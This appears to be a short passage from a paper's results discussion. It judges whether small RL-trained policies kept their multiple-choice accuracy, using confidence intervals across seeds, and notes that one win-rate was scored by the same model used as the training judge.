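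By the same standard, the Llama-3.2-3B policy trained with Skywork for helpfulness would fail. Its average loss was only 1.56 points, but the three seeds differed so much that the interval runs from about −9.5 to +6.3. Qwen3-1.7B trained with GPT-5-mini for harmlessness would pass easily, with an interval from about 0 to +1. This is decent evidence that it kept its multiple-choice accuracy, but its 85.1% win-rate was still judged by GPT-5-mini, the same model used to train it.
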